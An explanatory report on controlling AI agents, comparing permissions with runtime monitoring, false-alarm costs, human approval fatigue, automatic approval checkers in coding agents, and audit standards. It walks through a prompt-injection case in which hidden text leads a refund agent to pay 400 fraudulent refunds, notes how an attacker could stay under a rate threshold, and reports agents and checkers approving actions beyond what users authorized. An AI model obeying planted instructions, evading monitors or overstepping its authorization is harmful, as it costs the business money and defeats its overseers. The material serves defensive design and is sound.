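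Most companies seem to give their employees far more permissions than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells authorization software, and its partner in the study, Cyera, sells data security.

Only 4% of permissions are used, mostly because many people never open the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only four in 100 workers took any action in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 4% overall. If everyone held about the same number of permissions, the overall share used would be below 1%. Either the active workers hold nearly a quarter of all permissions, or the companies have described one result in two ways.

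The 17% figure is more relevant to agents because an agent working under an active employee's account would inherit about six permissions for every one the employee uses. Automated software often has excess permissions too. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

These figures describe people and conventional software. *SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to agents by examining 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. It confirmed that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, included actions beyond what the user's task required. However, this count doesn't measure what share of their permissions agents leave unused.

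A low usage rate shows that a company could remove many permissions, but a high one doesn't show that an agent is safe. Oso counts permission to read documents as fully used once someone reads a single document. The refund agent reads messages, looks up orders and pays refunds every day, so it would score 100%. *Ajar* (2026), which tests how much privilege an agent's defenses leave open, tries calls that the agent never made in normal use, because the dangerous ones don't appear in the logs of ordinary runs.

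### Misusing a right the agent properly holds

Suppose an attacker sends the support inbox a complaint about a kettle, with hidden text claiming that a product recall is under way and that the agent must refund $190 on each of 400 listed orders. The agent treats the refunds as part of its job and calls the refund tool 400 times.

At each call, the gateway checks that the credential is valid, the refund tool is on the agent's list, and the $190 refund is below the $200 limit. Every call correctly passes all three checks, but the retailer still loses $76,000.

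Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Better credentials wouldn't help, because the agent uses its own and the attacker never needs to steal any.

The permissions let the agent pay only the original buyers, so the attacker could profit only from orders placed by the attacker or an accomplice. Without that restriction, the whole sum could have gone straight to the attacker's bank account. But the $200 limit did not restrict the number of refunds.

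The retailer could cap the loss from 400 refunds at $20,000 by lowering the limit to $50, but staff would then have to handle every legitimate refund above $50. A rule that halts the agent after 20 refunds in an hour would limit the loss to 20 × $190 = $3,800, or 5% of the original loss, while still letting the agent issue ordinary refunds of up to $200.

If the rule only delayed further refunds until the next hour, all 400 could go through within 20 hours. An attacker who knew the threshold could request 19 refunds an hour, never trigger the halt and cost the retailer $86,640 in a day. Like a daily cap, the count has to cover every session. A faulty batch of kettles could also produce 20 honest complaints in an hour and halt the agent unnecessarily.

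### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can cause harm even when no single step is harmful, unlike in the refund attack, where every payment was a loss. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), an article on CIO.com, describes a security exercise on an IT-support agent that could read tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, a routine access request had led the agent to piece together a reorganization that nobody involved was cleared to discuss, although all of its calls were within policy. This is one tester's account of one system, but the same thing could plausibly happen elsewhere.

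Kaptein and colleagues give a formal account of why permissions miss such cases. They define a path as the ordered sequence of steps an agent takes on a task:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type might be a call to the language model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent. Before the agent takes its next step, a policy function estimates the probability that the step would break a rule:

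π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ is the path so far, s\* is the proposed step, and Σ is a shared record covering all the company's agents. In this account, access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it isn't. The retailer's $200 limit also uses the step's input, but it ignores the path too.

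A rule might forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read confidential data about a business deal. If the agent proposes the same email in two runs, having read the data only in the first, the rule requires the answer 1 (a violation) in the first run and 0 in the second. A function that doesn't use the path gets identical inputs in both runs, so it must give the same answer. However closely it examines the email, it will either block a harmless email or allow a forbidden one.

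The limit of 20 refunds works the same way. The 21st refund may be as ordinary as the first, and only the path shows that 20 others came before it.

Enforcing some rules also requires the shared record. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and passes a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own path, but information may have crossed the barrier between the two sides.

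Permissions can still prevent a forbidden sequence if the company denies the agent one of the steps. For example, an agent that can never email outsiders cannot send them the deal data. This also blocks every legitimate email to outsiders, which may be acceptable when a leak would be very damaging.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible version. Their system forbids any session that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends information out or changes something. It keeps a record of what the session has already accessed, even after a permission expires, because the information may remain in the agent's context. Extra permissions use up more of a limited budget as the session gets closer to the forbidden combination, with a multiplier of 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The proposal is untested. It is also partly runtime oversight,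 because its decisions depend on the session's history.

The refund agent has all three elements because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and pays out money. Under this rule, the retailer couldn't run it as designed. The retailer could split the work between two agents. One would read messages and fill in a form with an order number and a reason, and the other would pay refunds without reading messages. Hidden instructions would no longer reach the agent that pays, but it could still pay 400 refunds if it received 400 false forms.

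Kaptein and colleagues prove formally that rules about paths can express restrictions that fixed permissions can't, but companies still have to write good rules. Somebody has to label the deal data as confidential before a rule can protect it. In the IT-support exercise, somebody would have had to foresee that tickets, policy documents and a directory could together reveal a reorganization. The paper reports no experiments, and at least two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that builds a runtime oversight system.

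Combining many rules is difficult too. Their formula for the chance that a step breaks at least one rule is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, with one factor for each rule. If ten rules each give a probability of 10%, the result is 65%, enough to block many useful actions. The formula treats the rules as independent, although the same feature of the step may trigger several of them. Kyvvu's own scores are currently severity ratings, not measured probabilities.

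Path rules also depend on limits set in advance. If an agent can write and run its own code, the monitoring system may record a whole script as one step and miss the calls inside it, or the script may bypass the system. For high-risk uses, Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's ability to run code or confining it to a sandbox.

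## The cost and error rate of runtime oversight

A check based on what an agent has been doing can stop harm that permissions let through, but it requires a judgment in each case, so it will sometimes miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a legitimate one. False alarms can easily become the largest cost of oversight, because agents take many actions and very few are harmful.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

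Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones, which sounds like good performance. Each day it produces:

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms;
- 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 500 is real, and if staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need about 417 hours a day, which is the full working day of 52 people.

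Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Let H mean that an action is harmful and A that it sets off an alarm:

P(H|A) = P(A|H)P(H) / [P(A|H)P(H) + P(A|not H)P(not H)]

= (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0018

Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms outnumber real ones by more than 500 to one. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise 5,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about nine in a million.

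The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that looks for intruders in computer networks. His hypothetical site has a few dozen machines, which together write 1,000,000 log records a day, and suffers two intrusions a day that affect 10 records each. Even if the software flagged all 20 of those records, about a third of its alarms would be false if it also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, and about 98% would be false if it flagged one in every 1,000.

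Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators of power stations and mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

At a smaller company whose agents take 2,000 actions a day, the same rates produce 10 false alarms a day, which staff can review in under an hour. But a real alarm comes only about once every eight weeks, after more than 500 false ones, and by then the reviewer may have stopped reading alarms carefully.

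The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm is rare. During the attack on the retailer's refund agent, with 400 fraudulent refunds among perhaps 1,000 honest ones, the same monitor would raise 360 true alarms and five false ones. An alarm is far more likely to be correct during a burst of harmful actions than in a quiet month with only one.

### What a catch has to be worth

A company should pay for a monitor if:

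harmful actions caught × loss avoided per catch > cost of checks + cost of reviewing alarms

Suppose each check costs $0.001 in computing and each review costs $5, which is five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. Checking all 1,000,000 actions costs $1,000 and reviewing 5,009 alarms costs $25,045, for a total of $26,045. To break even, the company has to save an average of about $2,900 from each of the nine catches.

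Now suppose that permissions confine all the harm to 1% of the actions. For example, most of the company's agents might be able only to read public documents, while a few can move money or delete data. The company checks only those few agents' actions:

| | Check every action | Check the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 50 |
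| Cost of checks | $1,000 | $10 |
| Cost of reviewing alarms | $25,045 | $295 |
| Break-even loss per catch | $2,894 | $34 |

(Leaving out the cost of reviewing the nine true alarms gives $29 instead of $34.)

A monitor that stopped individual fraudulent refunds of $190 would lose money if it checked every action, but would easily cover its cost if it checked only 1% of them. Permissions and runtime oversight are therefore partly complements. A company that has already restricted its agents has fewer actions to check and can pay much less for oversight, so it makes sense for a company to set permissions first even if it values oversight more.

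The saving depends on the permissions confining harmful actions to the checked 1%. If two of the 10 harmful actions fall outside it, the monitor catches about seven, and the break-even loss rises only to about $41. The monitor still seems well worth its cost, but two harmful actions a day go unchecked. The formula also assigns every catch the same value. Stopping the first of 400 fraudulent refunds might save the whole $76,000 if staff then halt the agent.

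### People who approve and review

The calculation assumes reviewers always reach the right answer. If they wrongly dismissed half of the true alarms, the break-even loss would double, to about $5,800 when every action is checked. Studies of people supervising agents suggest that an error rate that high is not a pessimistic assumption.

NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval causes "consent fatigue", which it compares to attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until the person approves one. Users whose agent asks too often likewise learn to click "allow" just to keep working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while trying to get something done with it, and that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

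Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accept most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.999% of actions if only 10 in a million were harmful.

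In a more telling experiment from the second post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with consent fatigue.

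Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for automatic approval. The testers worked in a test environment where deleting a database would not have harmed them, and people are probably more careful with their own systems. The post also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half of them.

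A person who spent 10 seconds reviewing each prompt would also need about 2,800 hours for a million prompts. At the testers' catch rate, the reviewer would stop one or two of the 10 harmful actions.

People seem to pay more attention when they approve less often. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were surely about quality, not safety. But the figures give some support to one remedy NIST mentions, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance.

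Other users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. A company that requires human approval may therefore get less of it than its policy calls for.

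People also often miss defects when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect, though the instructions had warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee the code was correct. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They usually didn't suspect their failures, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks.

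Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code rather than checking it. Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

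Participants readily noticed defects when a failed test and a comment pointed to the problem, so reviewers may pay much closer attention to an alarm that explains exactly what is wrong than to a bare request for permission. The extra alertness may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, but the pattern is worrying for reviewers who face hundreds of false alarms between real ones.

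A better display may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of the participants noticed.

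Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

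Most of this evidence comes from small experiments with artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces. A trained fraud analyst reviewing refunds might do far better than a programmer who wants to finish a task.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

Human approval also scales badly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that approving commands becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or in parallel. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by letting a second model make most approval decisions.

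Anthropic calls its version "auto mode" and made it the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions go to a fast filter that outputs a single yes or no. The model reasons about an action at length only if the filter flags it. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

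Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Harmful actions are rare, so Anthropic would accept more misses to avoid many false alarms. If 10 in a million daily actions were harmful, the filter alone would catch about nine and raise 85,000 false alarms, while the full system would catch about eight and raise 4,000.

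The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody refused at the time or flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

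Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

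OpenAI's system, Auto-review, relies more on permissions. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that cross the boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate what happened inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review;
- 713 crossed the boundary with the reviewer's approval;
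- 7 were refusals, after which the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Scaled up to a million actions a day, Auto-review would interrupt them about 300 times, which would take 25 hours of human time at five minutes each. This is the best available evidence that permissions make oversight affordable in practice, although OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the use case and on how each company sets up its sandbox.

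Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. The false alarm rate among reviewed actions is probably no higher than that, because users may have been wrong to approve some of the refused requests. The saving also means less coverage, because the reviewer never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says that broad exceptions often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

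Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode against prompt injection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review was associated with a reduction of about two-thirds. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks turned off, so auto mode had almost no room to improve on that. According to the post, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the tests.

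### Telling the checker what is allowed

Independent results look much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included canceling computing jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the benchmark's limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the actions within them. The study found no statistical evidence that the checkers could tell the two groups apart.

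The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, which explains much of the gap between these results and the companies' own. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 actions that broke the rules, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered, so a careful human might have missed many of them too.

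Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

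Both kinds of error fell, whereas adjusting a detector's threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Using a stronger model did not reduce both. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set, up from 23.

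*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in models built for this kind of decision. When given examples that made the policy's boundaries explicit, most of the models improved from detecting 79–89% of violations to 95–99%, and their false-alarm rates fell from roughly 1–3% to 0.3–1.5%. At a million actions a day, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.3% would prevent 7,000 false alarms a day.

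So permissions can make oversight cheaper by reducing the number of actions worth checking and by providing a written statement of what the agent may do, which makes each check more accurate. The statement also improved the agents' behavior. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each of the three agents, none proposed an action outside the stated limits, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

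However, Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A company would have to write its own, and would again face the difficulty of predicting what an agent will need. Clear limits don't guarantee good decisions either. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because the potential damage looked small or reversible.

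The checkers are also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Unlike a fixed permission, such a checker may behave differently after launch than it did in a single test.

### Delay and blocked work

An automatic check can block an action without anyone reviewing the alarm, which removes part of the cost in the earlier calculation. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do its task. If only three in seven refusals end with a question to a person, as in OpenAI's illustration, and the other retries cost nothing, the break-even loss with every action checked falls from $2,900 to about $1,300. This saving is much smaller than the one from permissions, which reduced the number of checks.

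False alarms add up over long sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal. False alarms alone could produce that figure, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be true, but Anthropic doesn't say in the post how many of the refusals were correct.

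Claude Code also stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it ends the process instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would still reach the limit of 20 after an average of 5,000 checked actions.

Checks take time as well. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than unrestricted access, and Anthropic exempts routine edits partly to avoid the delay, but neither company's account gives the length of a check. Waiting for people probably takes much longer. If a user took two minutes to answer each request in OpenAI's illustration, 720 requests would delay the agent by 24 hours in total, and three requests would delay it by six minutes. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though heavier users may be more likely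 to turn it on.

Wrongly blocked actions could cause more disruption outside programming. A coding agent that can't run one command can often try another, but the retailer's refund agent has only one way to pay a customer. If a check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 1,000 refunds a day, four customers a day would have to wait for staff.

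## What auditors and insurers accept as evidence

Runtime oversight makes mistakes, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how often. A company's customers and insurers usually can't test its systems, so they depend on auditors' reports and the company's answers to their questions. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that corporate buyers increasingly use a report called SOC 2 to judge a vendor's security. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for these reports. A control that produces good evidence for them can help win customers, so a company has a reason to pay for it even if it prevents little harm.

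### Two controls in an audit

SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to others, so suppose the retailer also handles refunds for small shops that sell through its website. The shops want a SOC 2 report, so the retailer hires an independent accounting firm to produce one.

The auditor starts with the retailer's written controls. The auditor tests the design of each control by judging whether it would meet its objective if staff carried it out as written, then tests its operation by checking a sample of the occasions when staff should have carried it out. The auditor then gives an opinion in a report that the shops can read. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two types of report. A type 2 report includes an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a whole period, and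 describes the auditor's tests and their results. A type 1 report doesn't include an opinion on operating effectiveness.

Under one of the retailer's controls, the head of customer service reviews the refund agent's permissions every quarter and removes any it no longer needs. To test the control's design, the auditor checks that the list of permissions is complete and that the reviewer understands what the agent does. To test its operation, the auditor might pick two of the year's four reviews and ask for the list, signature and date from each. If the reviewer marked a permission for removal, the auditor also asks for proof that it was removed.

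This evidence is cheap to produce and easy to check, but it proves less than it seems to. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, warned them in 2013 that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review works. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, told Stojan that an agent that exists for only a minute never appears in a quarterly review. Even a perfect review would not stop the 400 fraudulent refunds, because the agent's job requires permission to pay refunds.

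Auditors need larger samples to test controls that operate more often. Suppose a manager has to approve every new permission for an agent, and the auditor finds an approval for all 25 permissions in a random sample. At 90% confidence, as many as 9% of all new permissions could still lack approval.

Suppose the retailer writes down a second control, that it notices and stops harmful behavior by the refund agent. The auditor can't test this because the control doesn't define harmful behavior or specify how much of it the retailer has to notice, or how quickly. The retailer could instead promise that staff investigate every alert about the agent within an hour. The auditor could then sample 25 alerts and check the response times, but this would test only what staff do after an alert. The retailer could pass every year even if its monitor missed half of all harmful actions, because the missed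 actions produce no alerts for the auditor to sample.

Sampling the agent's actions instead of its alerts wouldn't solve this. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 25 has a 0.025% chance of including at least one. The auditor would have to examine about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Staged attacks would test a monitor better. If the auditor sent 50 messages with hidden instructions, made sure that each led to a harmful refund request, and found that the monitor detected 45, the monitor's true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 79% and 96%. The auditor would also need to count false alarms on ordinary refunds, since a monitor that flagged everything would detect all 50 attacks. Auditors could therefore test monitoring, but they have no agreed set of attacks, time limit or pass mark.

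Some runtime oversight is as easy to audit as a permission. If the gateway halts the agent after 20 refunds in an hour, the auditor can send test refunds and see whether the 21st goes through. Financial auditors often test a fully automated control only once, because software applies it the same way every time, as long as the company controls changes to the software. One test isn't enough for a check made by a language model, which may judge the same action differently each time. Audits therefore favor fixed rules, whether set as permissions or enforced at runtime, over checks that rely on judgment.

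### Whether monitoring exists and whether it works

The main security standards require companies to monitor their systems as well as restrict access to them. These include ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, which applies to retailers that take cards.

| Standard | Access | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
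| SOC 2 | CC6.1–CC6.3: restrict access, authorize users before issuing credentials, consider least privilege | CC7.2–CC7.4: monitor for anomalies, evaluate security events, respond to incidents |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, Annex A | 5.15, 5.18, 8.2: set access rules, review and remove rights, restrict privileged rights | 8.15, 8.16: keep logs, monitor for anomalous behavior and evaluate possible incidents |
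| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | 7.2.4, 7.2.5, 7.2.5.1: review user accounts every six months, give software accounts least privilege and review them periodically | 10.2, 10.4.1, 10.7.2, 11.5.1: keep logs, review the important ones daily, detect intrusions and failures of security systems |

PCI DSS requires companies to review logs far more often than permissions, so auditors do consider monitoring. But none of the three standards sets a minimum share of harmful actions that a company must detect. PCI DSS also requires yearly penetration tests (11.4), in which hired testers attack the company's systems. The company has to fix the weaknesses they exploit, but it can pass even if its monitoring never detected the attacks.

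SOC 2 comes closest to testing whether monitoring works. AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, and those for CC7.2 include detecting "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" and checking that detection tools operate effectively. The first resembles an agent misusing a permission it properly holds. However, AICPA does not require a company or its auditor to address every point. *Common Criteria 7.2*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, turns the points into questions such as whether the company has detection tools and monitors them. A company can answer yes to every question without knowing how many attacks its tools miss.

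A SOC 2 audit also judges controls against the company's own commitments to its customers. If the retailer promised the shops to keep their order data private but said nothing about mistaken refunds, the auditor would have little reason to test whether anyone notices such refunds. SOC 2's processing integrity criteria cover whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. They fit an agent's mistakes better than the security criteria do, but the retailer can choose to leave them out of its report.

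Audits of financial reporting are stricter about reviews. The PCAOB's standard AS 2201 directs auditors to test the design (paragraph 42) and operation (paragraph 44) of whichever controls matter to the accounts, rather than listing access and monitoring requirements. In its 2013 warning, the PCAOB told auditors to examine how a reviewer decides what to investigate and whether the review is precise enough to catch a serious error. Those are the right questions to ask about monitoring an agent, but a serious error here means one large enough to mislead investors, and $76,000 in fraudulent refunds would probably be too small to matter in a large retailer's accounts.

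Target, a US retail chain, gained PCI DSS certification in September 2013. About two months later, attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million payment cards. According to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the staff of a US Senate committee, the attackers got in with credentials stolen from a contractor, and Target appears not to have responded to several automatic warnings from its monitoring. Its access restrictions also failed to stop the attackers from moving from the contractor's entry point to the payment systems. The case predates AI agents, but it illustrates why an auditor needs to check whether alerts lead to action that stops an attack.

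The way companies buy audits may add to the problem. In RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), Jake Nix warns that the market for SOC 2 reports is repeating the mistakes that led the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to collapse after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in this complaint. Still, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that added a difficult test of monitoring could lose clients to one that didn't.

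### Standards written for AI

AICPA's draft update to the SOC 2 criteria adds points of focus on model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). It would apply to audits that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt it earlier. If points of focus remain optional, the update will draw auditors' attention to these risks without requiring a test for them. AICPA's 2022 revision also added points of focus and left the criteria themselves unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). A separate proposal concerns how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A vague description can leave customers unsure whether the audit covered an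 agent.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for companies to plan how they will monitor an AI system in operation (A.6.2.6) and to keep event logs while it is in use (A.6.2.8). Certification covers a company's management processes, as it does under ISO/IEC 27001. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) notes that the standard does not provide technical testing specific to agents. The description is fair, although Drata sells compliance software that supports a competing approach.

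Other guidance for auditors also focuses on documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that vendor contracts contain audit requirements, examine procedures for tracking employees' use of AI tools, and check that the company reviews its policies every year.

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires companies to prevent an agent's tool calls from taking unauthorized actions or making decisions "beyond their intended scope", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Companies must also have outside experts test those calls at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a certification process in which AIUC helps the company fix gaps, then tests the working system for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, before an independent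 audit. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI offers to audit the company's policies, processes and operational controls.

Whether testing exposes the refund agent's weakness depends on what the testers try. Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, proposes to satisfy the rule on unsafe tool calls (D003) with lists of allowed tools and limits on their inputs, and the logging rule (E015) with a record of every policy decision. The retailer already has a list of allowed tools and a $200 limit, and all 400 fraudulent refunds complied with both. Testers would find the weakness only by trying many small refunds, because the gateway would block a single refund of $5,000.

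Passing a test also doesn't prove that the monitoring works. If the agent's model ignores a hidden instruction, the agent passes, but the test doesn't show whether the monitor would have detected a model that followed the instruction. To find out, testers have to make the agent misbehave or send the harmful call themselves.

*AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, describes attack tests, reviews of technical controls, and written policies as evidence. It also describes thousands of simulated attacks and a link to insurance through Lloyd's of London meant to give the tester a financial stake in the result. That could make testing more honest, since an insurer loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent. But AIUC also writes the standard and helps clients prepare for the test, so it has an interest in seeing them pass.

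Auditors could test oversight more directly if they had agreed measures. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC suggested measuring the time needed to "detect, contain, reverse, or reconcile erroneous actions". The retailer's auditor could start a run of false refunds and time how long someone takes to stop the agent and recover the money.

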